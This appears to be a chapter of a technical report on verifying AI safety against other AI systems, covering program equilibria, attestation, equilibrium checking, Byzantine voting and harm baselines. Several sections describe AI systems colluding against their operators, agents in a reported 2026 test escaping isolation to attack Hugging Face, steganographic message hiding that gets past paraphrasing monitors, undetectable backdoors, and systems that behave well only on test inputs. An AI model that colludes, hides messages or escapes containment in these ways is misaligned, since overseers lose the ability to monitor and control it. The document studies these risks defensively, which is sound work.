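
*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of models from three leading companies on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If that figure applied to the cross-check, both models would wrongly approve about 0.77 requests in a thousand, so the second model would catch fewer than a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

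That last step is speculative, because these studies use hard questions that models often miss, and errors at a rate of one in a thousand may behave differently. Some pairs of models also share errors much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In its four illustrative pairs, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A company could choose a pair that rarely shares errors. But nobody can certify independence from a few hundred test questions, and an attacker will look for inputs on which both models make the same mistake. A verifier should use the 10⁻³ figure unless the second check is of another kind, such as a small program that checks a proof.

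### Programs that read each other

Other AI systems may run a different program whose code the verified system can read. Game theorists study this case with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect.

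*Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies the game so that each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program. A **program equilibrium** is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. One example is a program that cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

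This works only for exact copies, and an extra space in one text makes both programs defect. The programs could run each other instead, but that brings back the endless regress that reflective oracles solve only in theory. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) has the programs search for proofs. An agent called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot.

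Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. This follows from **Löb's theorem**, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

To prove the theorem, let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then P is true", which the system can write down using a standard technique. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of P. By assumption, P is then true. The system has therefore proved that if Ψ has a proof, P is true. This is Ψ itself, so Ψ has a proof, and P follows.

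Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch (2019) proved a version of the theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a length k. Two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough, because the proof that they cooperate doesn't have to write out the endless regress of each program reasoning about the other's reasoning.

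*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a proof system for these bounded programs and checks the results in Lean. It also settles, for this proof system, an open question about how two programs play against each other. One defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the other cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. The program that needs a proof of cooperation can't be exploited, so it defects, and the other cooperates and gets 0.

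The safe design for a verified system is to grant another program access only after proving that the program won't misuse it. This guarantee covers every program that anyone could submit. The system refuses programs that are too complicated to analyse, which is safe but may not be useful.

The guarantee requires the submitted program to be the one that acts. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the possible outcomes of pure strategies are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Their example is a system that can distinguish test inputs from real ones and behaves well on the test inputs. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. This isn't always welcome, since two AI systems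 meant to check each other may cooperate against the people who run them.

#### Language models as readers and writers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play such games without a proof system. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 88%. Accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless ones, so the models weren't just recognising famous strategies. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

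Agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds of play, and each could read the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some were instructed to cooperate, some to deceive and some simply to score well. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but didn't score much higher than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types became more common, the score-maximising agents took over in a coin-collecting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

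These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably read code better. But 88% accuracy on short programs that weren't written to mislead a reader is much weaker evidence than a proof, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't attempt formal verification. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies to avoid the practical difficulties of proof search, but this gives up the soundness that made FairBot impossible to exploit.

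### Trusting an equal

Löb's theorem helps programs cooperate but makes it harder for one program to trust another's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the second effect the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose that the verified system acts only if it has a proof in some proof system T that the action is safe. It wants to hand a task to a copy, or to an improved successor, that follows the same rule. It would naturally reason that the copy will open a valve only if it has a proof in T that opening it is safe, and that whatever T proves is true. To rely on this reasoning, the verified system would have to prove in T that "if T proves the valve is safe, the valve is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then already prove that the valve is safe. If T proved such an implication for every statement, it would prove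 everything, including 0 = 1.

The FairBots avoid the problem because finding the proof of cooperation makes them cooperate, whereas a proof in T that a valve is safe doesn't make the valve safe.

A system with a proof system stronger than T can trust one that uses T, but the system using T can trust only systems with weaker proof systems. A system that starts a hundred levels up runs out of levels after a hundred generations of successors. Copies all use the same proof system, so they can't trust each other this way.

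In practice, the copy can send the proof itself. Once the verified system has checked it, it has its own proof in T that the valve is safe, without having to assume that T is sound in general. Outside verifiers can also use a stronger system than the AI does, as mathematicians do when they prove facts about arithmetic in set theory. The obstacle affects only a system that trusts all of an equal's conclusions in advance because of how the equal reasons. A proof that a gateway never serves a request without a valid code doesn't depend on how the AI behind the gateway reasons.

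### What the weights let a verifier prove

The programs in these games are a few lines long, whereas most of an AI system is a neural network with billions of weights. Someone with the weights can compute exactly what the network does on any given input, and could replay a copy's decision given the same inputs and random numbers. Proving something about every input is much harder, because a prompt of 100 words or word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms.

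Verification tools can prove limited properties of moderately large networks, for example that small changes to an image won't change its label. Language models are much harder to verify. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. They then used their understanding of how each network worked internally to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. Even for these networks, the accumulation of small errors without any pattern was a major obstacle to short proofs. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the behaviour of a leading language model.

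A hostile developer could also make the weights misleading. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use a digital signature to add a secret trigger to any classifier. A user who queries the altered network without knowing the key can't efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original. For some simple kinds of network, even a person with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. Both results assume that certain computational problems are hard to solve.

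Knowing the other system's weights therefore doesn't reduce Σ to one policy in a way that a verifier can use today, because the verifier can evaluate the policy on individual inputs but can't reason about it as a whole. Proofs are more practical for the ordinary code around the network. If each copy's network can act only through a short verified program, the model can allow the network to propose anything, and the verifier can still prove that every copy keeps its promise. The circular argument then works, because it needs only that promise.

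### Showing which program is running

A proof about a program doesn't help if the other machine runs a different program. Ammann answered this objection by pointing to cryptographic authentication, and the usual method is **remote attestation**. The machine has a chip with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When a program starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program and its weights. The verified system sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, which prevents the machine from reusing an old report. The verified system checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the hash of the program that the verifier examined.

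The hash is typically 32 bytes long, even for a model that fills a terabyte. Searching for other weights with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, unless someone finds a weakness in the hash function.

A report of this kind describes only what the machine loaded. The hash stays the same if an attacker later takes over the running program through a software flaw. It also stays the same when a copy receives hostile instructions in its prompt, so the proof has to cover every prompt. The report contains no information about any other AI systems that the same owner runs elsewhere.

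The machine's owner may be the opponent, with unlimited physical access to the chip. In 2025 the TEE.fail attack recovered keys that sign Intel's attestation reports by observing the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge a report that they are running any program. Attestation therefore protects well when the developer runs all the copies in its own buildings, but much less well when a hostile state has the hardware. If a is the probability of a forged report, the overall risk is at most ε + a.

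### Systems that change themselves

Attestation detects an official update because the new version has a different hash. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that detecting the update can't preserve a guarantee. He claims that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI will remain safe, and that every bounded method of verification will approve some unsafe system.

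By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to the property "this program is safe now if and only if it will be safe after its next change", and concludes that nobody can predict whether a system now known to be safe will stay safe.

That conclusion doesn't follow, and the preprint's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the change removes every answer except the one to input 0. A program that is safe before the change is therefore always, and predictably, unsafe after it. The hard cases in the proof are programs whose present safety is unknown. The claim is true for some other changes. Suppose that "safe" means answering input 0, and that the new version handles input 0 as the old one handled input 1. Predicting whether the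 new version is safe then means deciding whether the old one answers input 1, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

Even so, a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. It can approve the programs it has a proof for and reject the rest, including some that are safe, because guaranteed-safe AI needs only one useful system that passes.

The theorem about bounded methods covers only verifiers that check a system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs fixed in advance. Its evading system gives acceptable answers on that list and unacceptable answers on every other input. The system is therefore unsafe from the start, rather than becoming unsafe later, and a test on one randomly chosen input would almost certainly expose it. Random tests would miss a system that misbehaves on a single input, as in another of the preprint's results. But a verifier that reads the program isn't limited to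 a list of inputs. For example, the proof of the seL4 kernel covers every sequence of requests, including those nobody has tried.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors don't help, because each one needs its own supervisor. But the theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. A small proof checker that never changes can check proofs about systems far more complicated than itself, as long as somebody else finds the proofs.

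The preprint concedes that an algorithm can check a fixed finite system, though this may take an enormous amount of computation, and that restricting the permitted changes can remove the obstacle to predicting safety. It also accepts that a system avoids running uncertified if it stops for re-verification after each change. Its remaining claim is that no method can give exact guarantees for every system while allowing unrestricted self-modification without delays. This is true, but it doesn't show that verification must fail.

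In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes verifying a system continuously while it learns. This could be based on a method that keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that such methods need a great deal of data and don't yet scale to general settings.

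A company can already apply a cruder version to other systems by having its gateway refuse any program whose hash isn't on a list of verified versions. If re-verification takes two days and the other developer releases an update every week, the other system is locked out for two days in seven, unless its developer keeps the old version running during the check.

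## Opponents with known aims, and groups that cooperate

A company that refuses every program it hasn't verified can't deal with most outside systems, because their owners keep the code secret. The company may still know what those owners want. A supplier's AI that orders parts through the gateway probably wants the parts, and it doesn't benefit from the verified system's failure itself. The worst-case method doesn't use this knowledge.

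*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) argues that identifying the overall goals of a person or an autonomous robot is often easier than building a detailed model of what they do. A modeller who knows the goals can remove from Σ every policy that serves those goals badly.

### Safe in some equilibrium, or in every one

The usual test for which policies remain is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) uses it to build systems automatically. The method takes a specification for the system and a goal for each of the other agents, and returns a program for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. If all the agents follow the suggestions, the specification holds. Once the system's program is fixed, the suggestions also form an equilibrium among the other agents.

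In one example, computers A and B share files. Each aims to keep downloading but gains nothing by uploading. A can't guarantee itself any downloads, because B may never upload. But if A uploads once and then always copies B's previous step, B can keep downloading only if it keeps uploading, so A gets its downloads too.

This guarantee depends on the others following the suggestions. Fisman and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for a published technical standard, because programmers who implement a standard expect their programs to interact with others that follow it. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) describes a stricter, non-cooperative version, in which the specification must hold in every equilibrium.

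**Rational verification** addresses the same question for a system that already exists, as Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues explained in *Rational Verification*. The version in *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) starts from a given controller, just as the guarantee starts from a fixed π, and checks whether that controller enforces a property when everyone else acts rationally.

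*Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes between whether a specification holds in *some* equilibrium and whether it holds in *every* equilibrium. For safety, it must hold in every equilibrium, because the verified system can't choose which one the other agents will play.

A guarantee that the specification holds in every equilibrium is vacuous if the game has no equilibrium, because it is then true of any system, however dangerous. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium if the players can't randomise. The verifier therefore has to check first that an equilibrium exists.

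### A supplier at the gateway

Suppose the supplier's AI earns its owner 4 a day by placing orders, whichever setting the gateway is on. If it attacks, the company cancels the contract and sues, which costs the owner 30. A stolen record is worth 20 to the owner and costs the company 100. An attack succeeds 90% of the time on "open" and 0.5% of the time on "checked", with five guesses a day.

| Supplier's action | Its payoff on "open" | Its payoff on "checked" |
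|---|---|---|
| Place an order | 4 | 4 |
| Attack, if a record is worth 20 | −12 | −29.9 |
| Attack, if a record is worth 40 | 6 | −29.8 |

"Open" still fails in the worst case, but when a record is worth 20, the supplier gains more by ordering than by attacking, whichever setting the verified system chooses. The verified system then does best by choosing "open", which is worth 10. This is the only equilibrium, and its risk is 0.

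Now a rival firm offers 40 for a record, and an attack on "open" is worth 0.9 × 40 − 30 = 6 to the supplier. If the verified system always chooses "open", the supplier's best reply is to attack, which raises the risk from 0 to 90%.

The guarantee still fails if the verified system can choose again each morning. The supplier attacks if it expects "open", and the verified system prefers "checked" if it expects an attack. But the supplier orders if it expects "checked", and the verified system goes back to "open" if it expects an order. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. The gateway is on "open" on 94% of days, the supplier attacks on 3.4% of days, and the risk is 2.8% a day.

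The proof that "open" is safe therefore depends on no record ever being worth more than about 37.8 to the supplier. The company can raise this limit by changing the payoffs. If it requires a deposit that raises the cost of an attack to 100, an attack isn't worthwhile until a record is worth about 116. However, a deposit won't deter a system that doesn't value its owner's money. Fisman and colleagues regard their problem as a variant of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a good result.

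### What the tools can check

EVE, a program from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, tested it on servers that take turns to serve customers and exchange updates. Checking every equilibrium took 26 seconds with five servers and 336 seconds with six, where the model had 64 states. With seven servers, EVE didn't finish within the two-hour limit. Another example, in which up to eight players vote on access to shared data, had only nine states but took about 12 minutes. The researchers also tested EVE with two robots on grids of up to 10 × 10 squares.

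The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer, but if each extra server multiplies the time by 20 or so, a machine a hundred times faster could handle only one or perhaps two more servers in the same time. A better algorithm can't remove this growth in general, because the problem provably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Abate and colleagues report that no algorithm can always decide the question when three or more players each see only part of the state. EVE's models also contain no chance events, so they can't represent a guess that succeeds one time in a thousand.

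PRISM-games, a tool for stochastic games, can represent the guess, but its results are weaker in another way. It calculates one equilibrium that is best by a chosen measure, such as the highest total payoff, and doesn't check the others. According to *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020), even a one-shot game between two players can have exponentially many equilibria, so a method that has to find them all can't be fast in general. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) reports that its main limitation is the time needed as the number of players grows.

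A traffic example in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) shows why it can matter whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. Three cars arrive at a junction, and each can go or yield. Car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, cars 1 and 3 go, car 2 yields, and nobody crashes, so a verifier that checked only this equilibrium would report no risk. But the game also has a Nash equilibrium that the paper calls the fairest, because the payoffs are closest to equal. In that equilibrium, car 1 always yields, car 2 yields 86.4% of the time and car 3 yields 98.5% of the time, so cars 2 and 3 both go, and crash, about once in 500 encounters.

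A shared signal solves this problem. If all three cars can see the same fair coin toss, cars 1 and 3 can go on heads and car 2 on tails, and no car gains by ignoring the signal. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light works in much the same way. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added such equilibria to PRISM-games and found them easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

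The approach does have benefits. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* also describes two aircraft on a collision course, each with a neural network that advises its pilot to climb or descend. When the model assumes that both pilots want to avoid a collision, the aircraft reach a safe separation sooner than in a worst-case analysis, which allows for a pilot who steers towards the other plane. A worst-case verifier would therefore reject manoeuvres that work when both pilots want to avoid a collision.

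### Testing the assumption

According to *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020), a modeller can drop the assumption that other agents are hostile only if those agents are rational and the modeller knows what they want. An AI system's goals are hard to establish because developers choose how to train the system but don't write down its goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Both "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit every record from training, so a modeller who chose the first goal would have calculated the wrong equilibrium.

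The supplier's payoffs have the same weakness. The company knows what the owner wants, but the owner's AI may want something else.

Even with the right payoffs, the players may not reach an equilibrium. The junction has another equilibrium without crashes, in which car 2 goes and the others yield. If car 2 follows this one while cars 1 and 3 follow the one with the highest total, all three go and crash, although each is playing its part in a safe equilibrium. The 2022 paper shows how easily the expected equilibrium can change. When the modellers made car 2's driver reckless, by changing the payoff for a three-way crash from −1,000 to −4.5, the best Nash equilibrium became the one in which car 2 goes. That crash doesn't occur in either equilibrium, so modellers couldn't learn its payoff from records of normal traffic. Abate and colleagues add that agents increasingly learn as they act, which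 will require new verification techniques.

A hostile system can also imitate a self-interested one. Like the waiting attacker, it would place ordinary orders until a good opportunity came, so a year of such orders doesn't show that "open" is safe.

It is safer to rely on a limit for safety and use the equilibrium to show that the system is useful. On "checked" with five guesses, the 0.5% bound on theft holds whatever the supplier wants. In equilibrium, a supplier with the stated payoffs will also place orders, so the gateway should earn its 7. If the modeller is wrong about those payoffs, the company loses some business, but the bound still holds.

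### Several systems at once

Suppose ten AI systems, each run by a different company, vote on whether a request for a record is genuine. The gateway releases the record if at least four approve. Whether this protects the records depends on what connects the ten systems.

| Assumption about the ten voters | Daily chance that four approve a fraudulent request |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently on 1% of days | about 2 in a million |
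| At most three are hostile, and the rest vote honestly | 0 |
| All ten act together, and turn hostile on 1% of days | 1% |

The second row covers anything the three hostile systems might do. Computer scientists use the term **Byzantine** for a component that may behave in any way. The term comes from a story about disloyal generals in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

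The vote is simple because the gateway counts it. Without a trusted counter, the systems have to agree by sending each other messages, and agreement is possible only if fewer than one third of them are Byzantine. Three systems can't tolerate one. Suppose A tells B to close the gateway, while C tells B that A said to open it. B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying about A's order, so any rule for which one to trust fails in one of the two cases. Ten systems can tolerate three Byzantine ones, because three is less than a third of ten. Digital signatures remove the limit if messages always arrive on time, because C can't forge A's order. The limit returns if an attacker can delay messages indefinitely.

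Most outside systems are neither perfectly obedient nor bent on destruction. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore divides participants into Byzantine ones, altruistic ones that follow the rules even against their own interest, and rational ones that follow the rules only when they benefit. The paper's backup service, in which computers store each other's data, works if somewhat fewer than a third of the computers are Byzantine, even if all the others are selfish. But its equilibrium assumes that selfish computers deviate alone, so any that collude must count towards the Byzantine limit.

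#### Colluders and coalitions

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, 2006) defines an equilibrium as **(k,t)-robust** if no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together, and up to t further players can't harm the rest whatever they do. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k = 1 and t = 0.

Suppose each voter at the gateway pays a fine of 1 for approving a fraudulent request that fails, and receives 10 if the request succeeds. A system that approves alone loses 1, so honest voting is a Nash equilibrium. Groups of two or three would also lose, but any four systems can approve together and gain 10 each. If one system is hostile and approves everything, three colluders are enough. Honest voting is therefore stable only while k + t is at most 3, where k is the number of colluders and t is the number of hostile systems.

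Abraham and colleagues also proved that players can get the same robust result without a trusted referee, by talking among themselves, if there are more than 3(k + t) players. With ten players, this again means that k + t is at most 3.

A group of agents that coordinate their actions is a **coalition**, and the modeller has to treat it as one player. PRISM-games relies on the user to specify the coalitions and can't find any that the user left out. Abate and colleagues describe a more general check based on the **core**, the set of outcomes from which no group of players can profitably break away. In the main version, a breakaway counts only if it benefits the group whatever the other players do. This check still requires known goals, and it is as hard as checking for Nash equilibria.

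If a verifier can't rule out any coalition, the sound choice is to model all the other systems as controlled by one player. A vote among ten of them then adds no protection, because that player casts all ten votes. Requiring all ten approvals wouldn't help either, and would let a single broken system block every request.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them got round the isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those took part in the unauthorised attack. Some agents also risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

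A model with 1,200 separate players, each pursuing its own score, would have been wrong about both the number of players and their aims. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, a bound would have needed a k of at least 700.

The investigation's exact figures may be off. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the communication, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. But METR had the messages of the agents under investigation, so there is little doubt that the isolation failed.

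Agents can also coordinate without sending messages, so an audit of messages can miss it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models could see past prices but couldn't talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

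### Limiting what agents can tell each other

Engineers can try to keep a coalition from forming, or at least from sharing secrets, by limiting how much information each agent's output carries. A one-bit limit was enough to keep the contractor's AI and its accomplice within the gateway's tolerance. But separate limits don't work when several agents cooperate, because the accomplice can combine their bits. If eight AI systems know the code and each sends one bit, the accomplice can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 messages. That is enough to identify the right one of the 200 groups of five codes, so it gets in every time. The limit has to cover the whole coalition's output, and a company that adds agents has to give each of them a smaller share.

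Ordinary text can hide far more than one bit. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography, and *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models could do it. Most were poor at it, but GPT-4 was noticeably better. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

One defence is to have a trusted model rewrite every message in its own words, which destroys codes based on word choice. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found that, under the right conditions, the best hiding schemes they tried could get no more than 3 bits through per kilobyte of text. This is a large reduction, but 3 bits already raise the accomplice's chance to 4%, and a three-kilobyte message could reveal the whole code. The limit was also measured only on known schemes, so others might get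 more through.

davidad's plan to let AI systems only suggest where a proof search should look next would restrict collusion too. He argues that such suggestions are a poor channel for coordinating or for seeking power. The plan covers only tasks for which somebody has a checker.

Limiting how many bits agents can communicate protects a secret, but it doesn't make the agents independent. Copies of one program can follow the same plan without exchanging any messages, for example by all attacking on the first day that the gateway is set to "open".

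### Can collusion be made fragile?

Eric Drexler argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can use very capable AI systems safely by making them check each other. He thinks collusion is fragile when many systems with different knowledge, training and tasks have to take part, when they have little chance to communicate, and when a system gains by exposing the others, all of which the developer controls.

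The arithmetic supports his view if the systems really are different. Suppose a scheme works only if 50 systems all stay silent, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The scheme then survives with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the 50 are copies that all make the same decision, it survives 90% of the time.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, by contrast, that playing AI systems off against each other will stop working once they can reason about each other's code, because sufficiently intelligent systems can then act as a single agent. The programs that cooperate by proving things about each other show that such agreements are possible in principle. But those programs need to know each other's code, which a developer could keep from AI systems, at least if the systems aren't copies.

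davidad finds Drexler convincing, but only for large groups of systems in a carefully designed arrangement. For two systems in an unconstrained game, such as a debate in which each tries to expose the other's errors, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more capable.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle the matter, because it met few of Drexler's conditions. The agents came from one developer, worked on similar tasks and could communicate. But OpenAI had intended to block that communication, which is one of Drexler's conditions, and failed. A verifier who wants to use Drexler's argument therefore has to prove that the systems stay separated, for instance with a verified kernel like seL4. That proof wouldn't show whether systems trained on much the same data think alike, and nobody has a way to bound how alike they are.

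## What to guarantee when another system can cause the harm by itself

Some harms can occur without any action by the verified system. For example, an outside archive whose security the company can't control might also hold the company's confidential records. Suppose an opponent has a 4% chance each day of stealing a record from that archive, and the specification allows at most a 1% daily chance that the opponent obtains a record. No policy can meet this specification, because the chance is 4% even when the gateway is closed.

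The same thing happens whenever Σ contains a policy σ for which Pr(violation | π, σ) exceeds ε for every π. The verifier must then reject every π, including the inactive one. Deleting the archive theft from the model would let some policies pass, but the model would no longer be sound, so the designer has to change the specification instead.

### Risk compared with doing nothing

Ammann's programme thesis gives, as an example of a specification, an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if the verified system had stayed idle. For the gateway, doing nothing means "closed". The opponent can attack the archive and the gateway on the same day, and the table assumes that the two attacks succeed independently.

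| Setting | Value | Worst-case risk | 1% limit on the risk | Increase over "closed" | 1% limit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 4% | Fails | 0 | Passes |
| Checked, five guesses a day | 7 | 4.5% | Fails | 0.5 points | Passes |
| Open | 10 | 90.4% | Fails | 86.4 points | Fails |

The limit on the increase gives the sensible answer. It accepts "checked", which adds little to a risk that exists anyway, and rejects "open". ("Relative to" could also mean a ratio. That would be harsher when the archive is very safe, because going from 0.01% to 0.51% is a 51-fold rise.)

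The table compares the worst case in one setting with the worst case in the other. A verifier could instead compare the two settings opponent by opponent, and require that opening the gateway never raises the risk from any single σ by more than 1 percentage point. But Σ includes an opponent that leaves the archive alone while the gateway is closed and attacks both targets once it opens. Against that opponent, "checked" raises the risk from 0 to 4.5%, so it fails this requirement.

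Opening the gateway causes that opponent's response, and a modeller who assumed that the archive attacks would have happened anyway would miss this. However, if such responses count, only an idle system can pass, because Σ also contains opponents that attack the archive in response to any activity.

Comparing worst cases removes the veto, because the opponent could have robbed the archive anyway. But if the opponent is certain to succeed, the risk is already 100% when the verified system does nothing, so the system could publish the records itself and still pass.

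Limiting the increase in risk also changes what counts as a cautious model. Under an absolute limit, adding policies to Σ can only make a proof safer. Under a limit on the increase, a modeller who knows nothing about the archive and allows a 100% chance of theft will approve "open", because the risk can't rise any further. If the archive's real risk is 0.1%, "open" raises it to about 90%. The verifier therefore needs two models of the opponent, one that overestimates what it can do when the verified system acts and one that underestimates what it can do when the system is idle. In the example, the company needs evidence that the archive's risk is at least 4%.

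Small increases also add up. If the verifier recalculates the do-nothing risk before each action, fifty actions that each add 0.9 points can raise the risk from 4% to 49% without any of them breaking the limit. A strategic opponent can exploit this by splitting a large request into fifty small ones. Fixing the baseline at the start and setting a single budget for the whole period and all copies of the system would prevent this. With a budget of 1 point for 30 days, "checked" would use nearly all of it in two days, while a five-digit code would use about 0.15 points in the month.

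A fixed baseline gets harder to define as people come to rely on the system. If a hospital's doctors check patients' allergies through the gateway, closing it could kill someone. "Doing nothing" might then mean closing the gateway, leaving yesterday's setting in place, handing control to the staff, or never having built the gateway, and these can have very different risks. If the baseline is closing the gateway, and that harms a patient with probability 20%, a setting that harms a patient with probability 15% counts as an improvement. A system that first makes others depend on it can therefore loosen every later limit.

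### Never being the cause

Another repair is to require only that the verified system never causes the harm. This would stop the system from publishing records that the opponent was about to steal, provided the definition of "cause" covers harms that would have happened anyway.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so the bombing does not raise their probability of death. Most people would still say that the drone harmed them.

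Their definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value from the others. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we change the action and recalculate the outcome, but we may hold some other variables at their actual values. The rebels actually killed nobody, because the camp was already gone. If we hold that fixed and the drone doesn't bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

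An action harms a person if the outcome is worse for that person than a default level, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. **Strict harm** also requires that the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

A verifier can accept different policies depending on whether it forbids harm or strict harm. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car meets a stationary car on a motorway. It will crash in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, needs 10 to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less than hitting the other car would have. If those are the only options, a rule against harm rejects every policy, because both harm Bob. A rule against strict harm allows steering into the fence. But Bob claims that he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the modeller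 adds that option and Bob is right, steering into the fence becomes strict harm, so the verdict depends on which alternatives the modeller lists.

It also depends on the default level, for which Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, closing the gateway harms patients once the hospital is entitled to expect access. Setting the default this way handles reliance better than a do-nothing baseline does, but somebody has to decide what each user is entitled to.

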